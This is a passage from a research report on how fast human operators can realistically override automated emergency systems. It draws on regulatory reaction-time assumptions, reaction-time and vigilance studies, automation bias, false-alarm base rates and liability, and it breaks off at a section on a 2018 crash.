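*v* / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where *v* is the difference in speed. The other vehicle must hold its speed, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

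The formula follows from braking distance. A car braking at 6 m/s² needs a distance of *v*²/12 to remove a speed difference of *v*, and at the original closing speed it would cover that distance in *v*/12 seconds. The remaining 0.35 seconds allow for delay before full braking. If the car is travelling at 100 km/h and the other vehicle at 70, *v* is 8.3 m/s and the threshold is 1.04 seconds. A human driver would have to reach full braking within 0.35 seconds of that moment, or about 1.07 seconds after the sideways movement first became visible. UNECE sets this test for the machine, and the person has no role in it.

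### The pilot whom the certifier assumes

To certify an autopilot, a manufacturer has to show aviation regulators that a crew can recover if the autopilot fails, allowing for the time a pilot takes to react. Test pilots or engineers introduce a failure in flight or in a simulator, under the most critical conditions, such as the worst combination of weight, speed and altitude. The pilot recognises the failure, waits for a prescribed reaction time, and then begins to recover. The aircraft passes if the pilot can return it to normal flight without dangerous manoeuvres or excessive force on the controls.

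The FAA circular counts recognition and reaction separately. For a hardover, in which the autopilot suddenly drives a control surface to its limit, recognition should not normally take less than one second. A movement of the control column or wheel doesn't count as recognition by itself. The pilot has to feel the aircraft move, see an excessive bank angle or receive an alert. The reaction time comes on top:

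| Phase of flight | Recognition | Reaction | Earliest recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb, cruise, descent, holding | 1 s | 3 s | 4 s |
| Manoeuvring flight, approach | 1 s | 1 s | 2 s |
| Final phase of landing, for example below 80 feet | 1 s | None | 1 s |

Sherry and Bashatah treat the three seconds as time for recognition, but in the circular they begin only after recognition, so the officially assumed response is slower than their account suggests. If an autopilot disengages 0.2 seconds after the pilot presses the button, a sudden failure in cruise would last at least 4.2 seconds rather than 3.7. Even just before touchdown, recognition alone would normally use up a one-second limit.

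Gradual failures, which the circular calls slowovers, can take much longer to notice. A slow drift to one side in cruise "may go unrecognized for a significant period of time" unless the aircraft has a bank-angle alert. The circular therefore describes the cue that should reveal a slowover, such as the altitude alert in cruise or a changing vertical speed in a climb, rather than giving a number of seconds for recognising it. The pilot's reaction time starts from that cue.

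When the assumed pilot would react too slowly, the circular limits where the crew may use the autopilot rather than letting the manufacturer assume a faster pilot. Testers cause the worst failure during an approach, measure how far the aircraft sinks below its path before the pilot recovers, and compare the result with a slope that keeps the aircraft clear of obstacles. They use this to set a minimum height for using the autopilot. If a failure takes the aircraft further off its path in the same few seconds, the autopilot has to hand over at a greater height. Even for some autopilots whose failures don't disturb the flight path, the minimum is typically no lower than 50 feet above the runway.

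Protection has to be automatic where even an attentive crew would react too late. According to the circular, warnings of a stall or excessive speed sometimes come too late for the crew to prevent a dangerous change of speed. US rules therefore require a way to keep the aircraft within an acceptable margin of its normal speed range while the autopilot is on. An alert alone meets this requirement only if the manufacturer shows that it comes in time.

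Both approaches could apply to emergency response on the ground. If tests showed that guards needed eight seconds to cancel a false lockdown, a standard could permit automatic locking only on doors that could be wrongly locked for eight seconds without harm. That would protect people better than requiring the guards to act faster.

The binding regulation, as published in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), assumes only that the pilot begins corrective action "within a reasonable period of time". The times in seconds come from the non-binding circular, which describes them as acceptable assumptions. The regulator can therefore revise these times without changing the law, but they can also stay the same for decades without any legislator noticing, as the three seconds have since 1968. Nuclear engineers derive a separate time for each accident instead of using a common number.

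### Five seconds for an alarm on the trading floor

A faulty trading algorithm can cause large losses in seconds. EU law requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel immediately, as an emergency measure, any or all of their unexecuted orders at trading venues. The regulation calls this "kill functionality" but doesn't define "immediately" in seconds. Cancelling orders doesn't reverse trades that have already gone through.

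The regulation requires a firm's monitoring system to generate an alert within five seconds of the event that triggers it. Staff must then take remedial action "as soon as possible", with no fixed time limit, and this action can include an orderly withdrawal from the market. The firm must also test its emergency contact procedures, including its out-of-hours procedures, so that staff with enough authority can reach each other in time. Finding the person with the right authority takes longer than the automated system takes to act.

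A companion EU regulation on exchanges and other trading venues, available on EUR-Lex, gives the reasoning for the same limit. To be effective, an alert has to come almost as soon as the technology allows, which the regulation takes to mean "no more than five seconds". The limit is therefore based on what monitoring technology could do when the Commission wrote the rule, not on the damage an algorithm could cause in the meantime. An algorithm that wrongly sent 200 orders a second would have sent 1,000 before the latest permitted alert, and more before anyone had read it. Five seconds would be a poor model for a system that can injure someone in the first second, though it may be a sensible compromise for supervising a whole market.

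### Which way the limits point

The rules mostly give people between seconds and minutes to step in. The driver gets ten seconds and the cruising pilot at least four. The limits in minutes come from outside the table, as in the chemical plant, where an operator has two minutes to close a valve by hand. Some machines also get several seconds. A trading system has five seconds to raise an alarm, and a lane keeping system has four to strengthen its warning. Only the car's collision avoidance has to work within fractions of a second.

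Two rules allow a person less than a second to react, but only after the person has had about a second to see what is happening. The FAA lets testers assume no reaction delay just before touchdown, but only once the pilot has recognised the failure. Regulation 157 allows a shorter time for a driver approaching from behind in the next lane. Before the automated car changes lanes, it must check that this driver won't need to brake too hard. The calculation can assume that the driver starts braking 0.4 seconds after the lane change begins, but only if the car has already been moving sideways for at least one second with the other vehicle fully in its sensors' view. Otherwise the figure is 1.4 seconds.

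Every time for a person in the table is a minimum that the machine or its manufacturer must allow for, and every maximum applies to a machine or a company. This difference is more consistent than the difference in speed. It makes legal sense, because a regulator can refuse to approve a car that brakes too late but can't make a driver react faster. A one-second limit on how long a machine takes to obey a command would fit this pattern, but a one-second limit on the whole chain from hazard to effect would not, because it would put a maximum on a person.

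## How fast can a person notice, decide and act?

An adult waiting for a light to come on can press a button about a quarter of a second after it does. Drivers in a simulator took three and a half seconds on average to brake for a stationary car that did not look dangerous at first. A one-second limit that is easy to meet when pressing the button would be almost impossible to meet when braking for the car. Most of the difference comes from how much people have to work out before they move.

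### One light and one button

Simple reaction time is the time a person needs to give one known response to one known signal. *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) measured it in 1,469 New Zealand adults aged 18 to 65. A bull's-eye flashed on the left or right of a screen every 1 to 1.8 seconds, and participants pressed the same mouse button as fast as they could. After 20 practice attempts, they did this 120 times in about four minutes.

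The average reaction time was 231 milliseconds, including about 18 milliseconds of delay in the screen and mouse. Woods and colleagues estimate that detecting the target took about 131 milliseconds. Reaction times varied little between participants, with a standard deviation of 27 milliseconds, and each year of age added only about half a millisecond.

Even so, participants gave no valid response to 2.9% of the targets. A valid response had to come between 0.11 and 1 second after the flash, so the misses probably include both lapses of attention and premature presses. Including the 19 people excluded for doing unusually badly would have raised the figure slightly. Sherry and Bashatah's test requires that fewer than 0.1% of interventions be late, so a one-second limit would fail it even in this task, which needs no judgement. An operator might lapse less often when the alarm matters, but may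 also have to wait hours for it rather than a second or two.

### Choosing among several responses

An operator usually has to choose what to do. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Age-related slowing of response selection and production*, tested 1,466 people from the same group of volunteers on a task in which they pressed one button for a blue P and another for an orange P, a blue F or an orange F. The average time rose to 550 milliseconds. Each person's times also varied much more, with a trial-to-trial standard deviation of 162 milliseconds, up from 40.

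Participants took about 50 milliseconds longer to respond to letters that shared the target's colour or shape than to letters that shared neither, and they pressed the wrong button about 6.5% of the time. The computer shortened the gaps between letters when participants did well, which probably added to the errors. A guard telling a gun from a phone in a camera image has a similar but harder task.

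Hick's law describes how the time grows with the number of alternatives. In the form that Liu, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *How Relevant is Hick's Law for HCI?*, give for equally likely signals, the reaction time is

*T* = *a* + *b* log₂ *n*,

where *n* is the number of signals, each with its own response, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers measure for each task. The logarithm gives the uncertainty in bits, and each doubling of the number of signals adds one bit. The psychologist W. E. Hick connected ten lamps to ten keys, one under each finger, and lit a random lamp every five seconds. Each extra bit added about 0.2 seconds. He had only two participants, one of whom was Hick himself after more than 8,000 practice trials.

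Suppose *a* and *b* are both 0.2 seconds in a control room where every alarm has its own button. The operator then needs 0.2 seconds to react if there is only one possible alarm, 0.4 seconds for two, 0.6 for four, 0.8 for eight and 1 second for sixteen.

Menus add to the delay. If the same operator had to reach one of eight overrides through three menus with two options each, the three choices would take 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 seconds, because the constant *a* is added for each choice. Liu and colleagues therefore argue that Hick's law is a reason against splitting a long list into smaller groups, although designers often cite it as a reason to do so.

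When some signals are more likely than others, the average of log₂(1/*p*) replaces log₂ *n*, where *p* is the probability of each signal. If one of the eight alarms accounts for 90% of all alarms and the other seven are equally rare, the uncertainty falls from 3 bits to 0.75, and the average time from 0.8 to 0.35 seconds. This average mostly reflects the common alarm. The law gives 1.4 seconds for each rare alarm, but people respond to very rare signals somewhat faster than it predicts.

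Reaction time may depend more on how rarely a signal appears than on the number of buttons. In most experiments, adding signals also makes each one appear less often and less recently. In *The contribution of stimulus frequency and recency to set-size effects*, van 't Wout (2017) held frequency and recency constant for some signals, and for these the effect of adding alternatives shrank by about two-thirds. An operator with only two buttons could therefore still be slow if the last real emergency was a year ago.

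Practice and good layout help a great deal. In one experiment that Liu and colleagues review, two months of practice cut the extra time per bit from 73 to 23 milliseconds. In another, participants rested their fingers on small vibrators and pressed whichever one buzzed, and adding more vibrators hardly slowed them. A designer can get part of this benefit by putting each override next to the picture of the door or valve it controls.

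Some psychologists have concluded that reaction times seldom exceed one second, however many signals there are, in tasks where participants know in advance which response each signal calls for. This seems to support a sub-second rule only for tasks of that kind. Liu and colleagues doubt that Hick's law, the logarithmic relationship between the number of choices and reaction time, holds in complex tasks with a lot of decision making. The law can therefore be used to estimate how long an operator takes to find the right button, but not how long they take to judge whether an alarm is false.

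### Cancelling a movement already begun

An operator may start to confirm a lockdown and then notice that the "gun" is an umbrella. Psychologists study this kind of reversal with the stop-signal task, in which participants press a left or right key to match an arrow. On about a quarter of trials, a stop signal appears shortly after the arrow, and participants try not to press. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) sets out common methods for the task.

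When a person stops successfully, there is no key press to time, so researchers infer the stopping time by treating each trial as a race between two processes. The pressing process starts when the arrow appears, and the stopping process starts at the stop signal. The key goes down if the pressing process finishes first. The computer slightly lengthens the delay before the stop signal after each success and slightly shortens it after each failure, until the person stops about half the time. The two processes then finish at roughly the same moment, so the stopping time is approximately the person's usual time to press minus the delay.

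*Temporal cascade of frontal, motor and muscle processes underlying human action-stopping* (Jana, Hannah and colleagues, 2020) reports average stopping times of 204 to 219 milliseconds in five small laboratory studies. In one of them, the stop signal came on average 237 milliseconds after the go signal and stopping took 216 milliseconds, so the stopping process finished about 453 milliseconds after the go signal, close to the average press at 470.

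The muscles respond sooner than these times suggest. In the first two studies, with 42 participants, activity in the hand muscles began to fall about 147 milliseconds after the stop signal. Jana and colleagues suggest that once muscle activity passes a certain level, the finger completes the press anyway. *Global Motor System Suppression as the Primary Mechanism of Human Action Stopping* analyzed single trials and also found that muscle activity ends before the inferred stopping time. Jana and colleagues estimate that participants never began to stop on about 4% of stop trials.

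People can cancel their own movement well within a second, but only until the finger has moved too far to stop. After that, the operator has to override the machine, which takes a new decision and a new movement. A control that acts on release rather than on first contact would give the operator slightly more time to cancel.

People who expect a stop signal also delay their responses to wait for it, so Verbruggen and colleagues recommend keeping stop signals to a minority of trials. Guards who have seen many false gun alerts might similarly hesitate over a real one.

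### Braking for something unexpected

Drivers, like most operators, have to react while they are busy with something else. *Driver reaction times to familiar but unexpected events* (Coley, Wesley and colleagues, 2008) compares several trials in a car simulator at TRL, a British transport research company. It divides a reaction into four stages: detecting something, identifying it, deciding what to do and doing it. An experiment can shorten the middle stages by telling people what will appear and how to respond.

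| Event in the simulator | Response | Average | Median | 85% had responded by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car or pedestrian emerges into the driver's path | Brake | 0.85 s | 0.81 s | 1.02 s |
| A red bar appears on the screen, as announced | Flash headlights | 1.12 s | 1.05 s | 1.38 s |
| The vehicle ahead brakes | Brake | 1.30 s | 0.99 s | 2.01 s |
| A gantry over the motorway collapses | Brake | 1.53 s | 1.35 s | 1.84 s |
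| A stationary vehicle comes into view far ahead | Brake | 3.52 s | 3.35 s | 4.79 s |

Drivers braked fastest for an emerging car or pedestrian, a danger that is easy to recognise and has an obvious response. Hardly anyone has practised responding to a collapsing gantry, and drivers facing one could brake, steer or do neither. Drivers took longest to respond to the stationary vehicle, at 3.52 seconds, because it was so far away that they may not have seen it as a hazard at first. Much of that time may have passed before they saw a need to brake.

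The red bar is the closest of these to an alarm in a control room. Drivers knew that it would appear and had a single response ready, but they still took at least one second on average, longer than drivers who braked for a pedestrian. They were also driving, and people react more slowly when reacting is not their main task. The bar came from a trial on fatigue, and Coley and colleagues warn against comparing the trials too directly.

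Experiments on real roads give similar times. *Brake Perception-Reaction Times of Older and Younger Drivers* describes a study of unsuspecting people aged 20 to 40, 65 to 69, and 70 or over, who drove their own cars normally. According to Coley and colleagues, the researcher, Lerner, had a large barrel rolled out in front of the drivers. They took an average of 1.5 seconds to brake, and 85% had responded by 1.9 seconds. In the experiments in *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations*, drivers took an average of about 1.1 seconds to brake for an unexpected object.

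### When the clock starts

All these times depend on when researchers start timing. *A farewell to brake reaction times?* (Markkula, Engström and colleagues, 2016) analysed recordings of 116 real rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes involving cars, trucks and buses. It measured how quickly the vehicle in front grew in the driver's view, relative to its apparent size, because this rate shows how soon the two will collide. Drivers typically began to brake less than a second after the rate reached a certain level, and reacted faster in more urgent situations.

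Earlier work put the reaction to a surprise at 1.5 seconds or more, counted from an event such as the brake lights coming on. Markkula and colleagues argue that drivers are reacting fairly quickly to the growing image of the car ahead, which comes later, rather than slowly to the brake lights. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out that real traffic conflicts often have no clear event from which to time a response, and therefore favours modelling the response as a gradual change of belief as surprising evidence builds up.

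This matters for a standard because a manufacturer could show sub-second reactions by starting the clock late. Many operators would pass if the clock started only when the danger had become obvious. But a quick reaction to an obvious danger can still come too late, and 116 of the events that Markkula and colleagues collected ended in a crash. The available time starts with the first sign of the hazard, so a test has to time the operator from that point too.

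### Taking control and understanding the situation

People who have handed a task to a machine have to work out what is happening before they can act sensibly. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) timed how long drivers took to pull a trigger behind the steering wheel after the car signalled them to take over. The average was 3.55 seconds after the researchers multiplied the measured times by 1.35 to allow for surprise, which implies a measured average of about 2.6 seconds.

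The correction is rough. Coley and colleagues trace a figure of 1.35 to an experiment in which drivers braked for a horn they expected or for a buzzer that sounded at long, random intervals. A surprise buzzer may slow a driver less than having to take over a moving car in traffic. The virtual-reality study also uses the average of 3.55 seconds as the threshold for a safe takeover, although many drivers must take longer.

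A driver who has pulled a trigger to accept control may still need several seconds to understand the situation on the road well enough to use that control. Earlier studies suggest that about seven seconds may allow a safe takeover, according to *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025), a review of cars that drive themselves under limited conditions and require the driver to take over on request. Participants in Lu and colleagues' study were still getting better at judging the speed of surrounding cars after 20 seconds.

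Hua and colleagues find no generally accepted threshold for a safe takeover time. They consider the ten seconds in the UN regulation often sufficient for a driver who has been doing an undemanding task. Drivers may need longer if they are deeply absorbed in another task or face a sudden obstacle or city traffic. They also report that some drivers fall asleep or leave their seat while the car is driving, and no time limit on a takeover request would work for them.

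Who notices the problem also matters. Sherry and Bashatah distinguish a person who sees the automation do something wrong from a person who is handed control because the automation cannot interpret the situation. The person who sees the mistake already knows part of what is wrong. On Air France flight 447, ice in the airspeed sensors produced conflicting readings, and the autopilot disconnected at night over the ocean, in a storm. The crew immediately had control, along with a stream of error messages that did not make clear what was happening. Test pilots know which fault is coming, so they do not have to work out what is wrong.

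### The slowest responses

A rule about overrides has to hold in nearly every emergency, so it must account for slow reactions as well as the average. When the vehicle ahead braked in the simulator, the median driver braked in 0.99 seconds, just within a one-second limit, but 15% of drivers took more than two seconds. When a car or pedestrian emerged, the median was only 0.18 seconds shorter, but 85% of drivers had braked by 1.02 seconds.

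The gap between these two events is even wider among the slowest drivers. If the times are lognormal, with the medians and 85th percentiles that Coley and colleagues report, the slowest driver in a thousand needs about 1.6 seconds to brake for an emerging car or pedestrian and about 8.2 seconds for a braking vehicle. These values are extrapolations, but comparing only the medians would make the two situations seem almost the same.

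Published reaction times can also leave out the people who did worst, because someone who never responds has no reaction time:

- Woods and colleagues counted a response after more than one second as a miss, so it did not enter the average.
- Markkula and colleagues excluded 11 events in which the driver was still looking away at the moment of collision or closest approach, and 13 in which the driver had last had their eyes closed.
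- Sherry and Bashatah could not use 13 of 48 accidents, in some cases because the operator never intervened.

These exclusions make sense in research on how people react. But a standard based on the same averages would be too optimistic, because a faulty lockdown or a runaway machine does the same harm whether the operator reacts late or not at all. A compliance test should count every missing response as a late one.

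### When one second is realistic

A person can respond within a second if they are alert, are looking at the right place, expect one particular signal, and have one movement prepared and a hand on or near the control. The signal must also justify the response by itself, so that the person has nothing to check.

In some jobs, a person knows roughly what to watch for and how to respond. During the trial run of a new machine, for example, an engineer might stand at the stop button with instructions to press it if anyone crosses a painted line. She could usually press it within a second of someone crossing, at least for the first few minutes. A pilot just before touchdown is in a similar position, and American guidance assumes no reaction delay at that point.

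A guard who supervises a gun detection system normally lacks most of these conditions. He may be hours into a quiet shift, when attention tends to fall, and he is probably watching other screens or talking on the radio. Real alerts are rare and can come from any camera. He also has to choose between several responses, such as releasing the doors, calling the police or letting the lockdown continue.

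The biggest difficulty is that the guard should override the lockdown only if the gun alert is wrong, and no separate signal tells him when it is. He has to judge from the video, for example by recognising the "gun" as an umbrella. He could easily acknowledge the alert within a second, but a rule that counted this as human intervention would measure how fast he acknowledges alerts instead of how fast he decides whether to override the lockdown.

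The experiments above tested drivers and volunteers at keyboards, not guards or dispatchers, so the exact times may not carry over. But the causes of delay also apply to guards and dispatchers, and a designer can remove some of them. The display can open with the frame that triggered the alert, with a single release button beside it, and regular drills can keep the response familiar. A second sensor could even provide the missing signal when its reading conflicts with the camera's. But the system could then delay the lockdown automatically until the guard had looked, so he would no longer need to react within a second.

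## What does haste do to the quality of the decision?

People who must decide faster usually take in less of the evidence, so they make more mistakes. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports that people without time pressure take five to six seconds on average to decide whether two photographs show the same stranger. In an earlier experiment cited in the paper, people who saw the photographs for 0.2 seconds were right about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Those who saw them for two seconds were right almost 90% of the time, about the same as people with no time limit.

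In another experiment, however, both novices and professional facial examiners did worse with two seconds of viewing than with 30. Both experiments limited only how long the photographs stayed on the screen, whereas an operator under a one-second rule would have to look, decide and press a button within that second.

Haste also worsens professional judgements that involve more than looking. In *The PERFORM Study*, doctors training in obstetrics and gynaecology answered 73.2% of questions correctly without a time limit and 49.6% with one. The timed questions were harder, but adjusting for difficulty raised the timed score only to 56.5%.

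### Falling back on the machine's answer

An operator without enough evidence of their own can still use the machine's answer. Automation bias can be very strong, even among specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

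Time pressure seems to increase people's reliance on an AI's suggestions. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimates on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The experts' reliance on the AI averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, on a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it).

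But the experts abandoned a correct first estimate after wrong advice equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 cases (about 7%) each. Their final estimates in these cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, though with so few cases that difference could be due to chance.

Relying on the machine can be sensible for someone in a hurry. Hua and colleagues showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered alone, then could change their answers after seeing those of a simulated recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time. The system's help improved their accuracy most when they had seen the faces only briefly. Even with this help, they were less accurate on average than the system alone, and in all three conditions their accuracy fell when the system was wrong. The system made only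 two errors in each block of 26 pairs, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether haste makes people accept more of the system's errors, which are the cases that matter most for an override.

Studies of time pressure may disagree because some show people the AI's advice before they make their own decision and others show it after. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments with non-experts. In one, participants saw the AI's prediction first, and those with more time were better at rejecting wrong predictions. In the other, they made their own decision first, and those with more time were more likely to adopt the AI's recommendation. In both experiments, people with little time tended to keep whichever answer came first. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found a marginal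 increase in over-reliance when the AI's advice came after the person's own decision, but cautions that the result probably depends on how rushed people were at each stage.

With a human on the loop, the system has already acted by the time the guard starts to decide, so a hurried guard is likely to let a lockdown stand. A guard who has learned to expect false alerts may instead cancel the lockdown before looking at the video.

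### Where pressure did less harm

Trained people can resist bad advice under a deadline if they have already formed a view. Mastrianni and colleagues tested this with 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians from six US health systems. In each of 12 simulated trauma cases, the clinicians listened to a spoken report of about 90 seconds and had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide whether the patient needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In half the cases, a simulated AI displayed the patient's data and then made recommendations, a quarter of which were deliberately wrong.

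The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with this support as with no AI. Wrong recommendations appeared before 71 of the decisions were final. In two of these, clinicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one, and in six they made a wrong first choice after the recommendation appeared. In another 26, they had already chosen the wrong answer before it appeared. The AI made its recommendations only at the end of the report, when most of the clinicians had already decided. By contrast, a guard who first learns of an incident from the alarm has not already formed a view, and 30 seconds is much longer than one second.

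Experience also helps. In the pathology experiment, people with more years in the field relied less on the AI. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* measured whether the AI misled doctors diagnosing ear infections, with values above 1 meaning that it did. Medical students scored 1.4, and clinicians with at least 11 years of experience scored 0.9. Doctors see many cases and often find out later whether they were right. Few guards see a real gun alert, so years in the job may protect them much less than regular drills with staged errors.

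Extra time does not guarantee independent judgement. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake took longer to decide, but they tended to defer more to the AI when it was wrong. Explaining the machine's advice may not be enough either. *Transparent systems, opaque results* tested an aid that recommended a manoeuvre to the left or right. People followed 75.3% of its correct recommendations and 56.6% of its wrong ones, so they noticed some of the errors. Making the aid more transparent did not significantly reduce how often people followed wrong advice.

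### Watching a system that rarely fails

Time pressure and automation bias affect operators who are watching the screen, but after a long quiet period an operator may not be watching. In 1948 the psychologist N. H. Mackworth reported that people watching for brief, occasional signals missed more of them after the first half hour (recounted in Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*). A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment, people who had a 30-second interruption every five minutes missed far fewer signals late in the session, and their reactions slowed much less. A standard would probably achieve more by prescribing breaks and feedback than by telling operators to stay alert.

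Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) write in *Advances in vigilance research* that the decline in vigilance is among the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but that researchers still disagree about its cause. Klein and Feltmate discuss three possibilities. People may become worse at telling a signal from the background, become more reluctant to report a doubtful signal, or stop attending to the display. The remedy depends on the cause, since a clearer picture would help people who have trouble telling the signal from the background but do little for someone who has stopped looking.

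Long gaps between interventions slow people down too. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) had 12 volunteers supervise a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes and judge whether each of its significant changes to speed, heading, altitude or flaps was correct. The volunteers reacted more slowly after longer gaps between changes. Those gaps lasted 8 to 92 seconds, whereas an operator of an emergency system may wait days between interventions.

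In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, drivers made repeated trips with a system that worked reliably until it failed at the end of the last trip. 86% intervened only after passing a speed limit sign too fast, and two (9%) hit an obstacle. Many people can therefore react late even when they are sitting at the controls. We can't tell whether habit made these drivers late, because drivers new to the system might have done no better.

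Operators may not notice that their own checking has become superficial. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote computer code. They readily recognised faulty code when an automatic check visibly failed, but they often missed defects that the checks did not catch, while feeling highly confident. A false lockdown is more like these hidden defects, because the system reports no failure when it mistakes an umbrella for a gun. An auditor would therefore learn little by asking operators whether they felt in control.

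### One real alarm in a hundred

Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if real emergencies are rare. Suppose that a detector examines a million events a year, of which one in 10,000 is a real emergency. It catches 99% of the real events and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

- Of the 100 real events, it flags 99.
- Of the 999,900 harmless events, it flags 9,999.

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, or 0.98%, are real. The operator would see about 28 alarms a day, but a real one only every three or four days. The detector correctly classifies 99% of real emergencies and 99% of harmless events, but harmless events are so much more common that false alarms outnumber real ones.

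Now suppose every alarm starts a response, which the operator can stop. The table shows a year's results for operators of different accuracy, assuming each operator judges real and false alarms equally well.

| Operator | Needed responses stopped | Mistaken responses that proceed | Share of remaining responses that are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervenes | 0 | 9,999 | 0.98% |
| Right 95% of the time | 5 | 500 | 16% |
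| Right 70% of the time | 30 | 3,000 | 2.3% |
| Guesses | 50 | 5,000 | 0.98% |
| Stops every response | 99 | 0 | – |

The last column follows from a rule of probability called Bayes' theorem:

odds after the check = odds before the check × (share of real alarms let through / share of false alarms let through).

Before the check, the odds that an alarm is real are 1 to 101. An operator who is right 95% of the time lets through 95% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones. The odds for an alarm that passes are therefore 19 times higher, at 19 to 101, which is a probability of about 16%. An operator who guesses lets through half of the real alarms and half of the false ones, so the odds don't change and half of the needed responses are blocked.

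An operator who stops every response makes the right decision on 99% of alarms, because those alarms are false, but also blocks every response that is needed. Measured by accuracy alone, this operator scores higher than one who judges each alarm carefully and is right 95% of the time. A compliance test should therefore report separately how often operators block needed responses and how often they allow unneeded ones.

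The example also assumes that the operator's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. But an umbrella that the detector mistakes for a gun may well fool an operator who glances at the same frame. A hurried check could then remove far fewer false alarms than the operator's general accuracy would suggest.

### Which mistake costs more

A hurried operator can stop a response that was needed or let a mistaken one proceed. Stopping a train for a false earthquake warning delays the passengers, but overriding the brakes during a real one could leave the train at full speed when the shaking arrives. Sending a drone by mistake wastes a flight. Sending armed police to a student who has no gun can endanger the student, and people can die if the police are recalled from a real shooting.

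Opposite errors can differ in severity even within one medical test. Rosbach and colleagues explain that a genetic test is reliable only if a large enough share of the sample's cells are tumour cells. Overestimating that share when it is too low can lead to a false negative and misguided treatment, while underestimating it generally does less harm.

The difference can determine whether an override does more good than harm. The next table sets the harm of one mistaken response at one unit and applies two different harm values to the errors in the previous example.

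| Operator | Total harm if stopping a needed response costs 1,000 units | Total harm if it costs 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| Never intervenes | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Right 95% of the time | 5,450 | 550 |
| Right 70% of the time | 32,700 | 3,300 |
| Guesses | 54,500 | 5,500 |
| Stops every response | 99,000 | 990 |

In the first system, an operator who is right 70% of the time more than triples the harm compared with having no override. The operator would have to be right about 91% of the time to do more good than harm. In the second system, the same operator cuts the harm by two-thirds. But stopping every response would cut it further, which suggests that this detector should not start such a response by itself.

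If haste reduced an operator's accuracy from 95% to 70%, the override would become harmful in the first system but only less useful in the second. A single sub-second rule for both systems would not account for this difference. Whether a standard should give operators a fast override depends on how accurate they are at that speed and which error is worse.

### Who takes the blame

If people can't reliably make a good decision in the time allowed, a legal duty to make one may do little except determine whom to blame. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, argues that a regulator who requires people to do what they can't reliably do is in effect requiring them to breach their duty. The operator becomes a "liability sponge" who absorbs the blame for defects in the system's design. Htin describes social workers using predictive software who are blamed for ignoring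 the data if they override the software and a tragedy follows, or for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

The argument rests on the Learned Hand formula, which US courts often use to decide whether someone was negligent. A person is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of taking a precaution, *P* the probability of harm and *L* the size of the loss. Htin objects that *B* has no clear value when the precaution is to check an AI that detects patterns people can't see. Courts may then judge with hindsight and infer from the accident itself that someone failed to take care.

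A sub-second rule could make it easier to blame operators unfairly after an accident. The system's log would show that the operator had a working button and a full second to press it, which would look like negligence to anyone who doesn't consider how much the operator could have understood in that time. This criticism doesn't apply to a limit on the machine's own response time, which the manufacturer can meet.

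Defenders of human oversight reply that someone should still be answerable. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* that responsibility is easier to establish when a person supervises an AI system, because that person can often be designated as the responsible party. This only partly answers Htin, who objects that the designated person is often the wrong one.

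*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets a stricter condition, that the system's behaviour must be traceable to a person who understood the system and could influence it. Overseers also have to know that they may override the system, train on cases in which it is wrong, have the relevant information when they decide, and face no career penalty for slowing things down. A guard with one second and a blurred frame would not meet this condition. The manager who had weeks to examine the detector's error rates before approving automatic lockdowns might. A standard could make that manager responsible for the system and hold the guard responsible only for decisions that trained guards can make reliably in the time available.

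An imperfect check can also correct many mistakes. The operator who is right 70% of the time stops about 7,000 mistaken responses a year, which is a good reason to keep the override where a wrong veto does little harm. Htin doesn't propose removing people either. He would require organisations that use AI to train operators for its failures and design displays around human limits. Developers would have to prove that people can oversee what they sell, because a developer can usually prevent the harm at lower cost than the operators who would otherwise have to catch it.

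## What happened when people had only seconds to intervene?

The closest real match to a one-second rule is a fatal 2018 crash in which a test car's software held back emergency braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or its operator could take over. In three other well-documented cases, people had from several seconds to several minutes, and the intervention still failed.

### One second in Tempe

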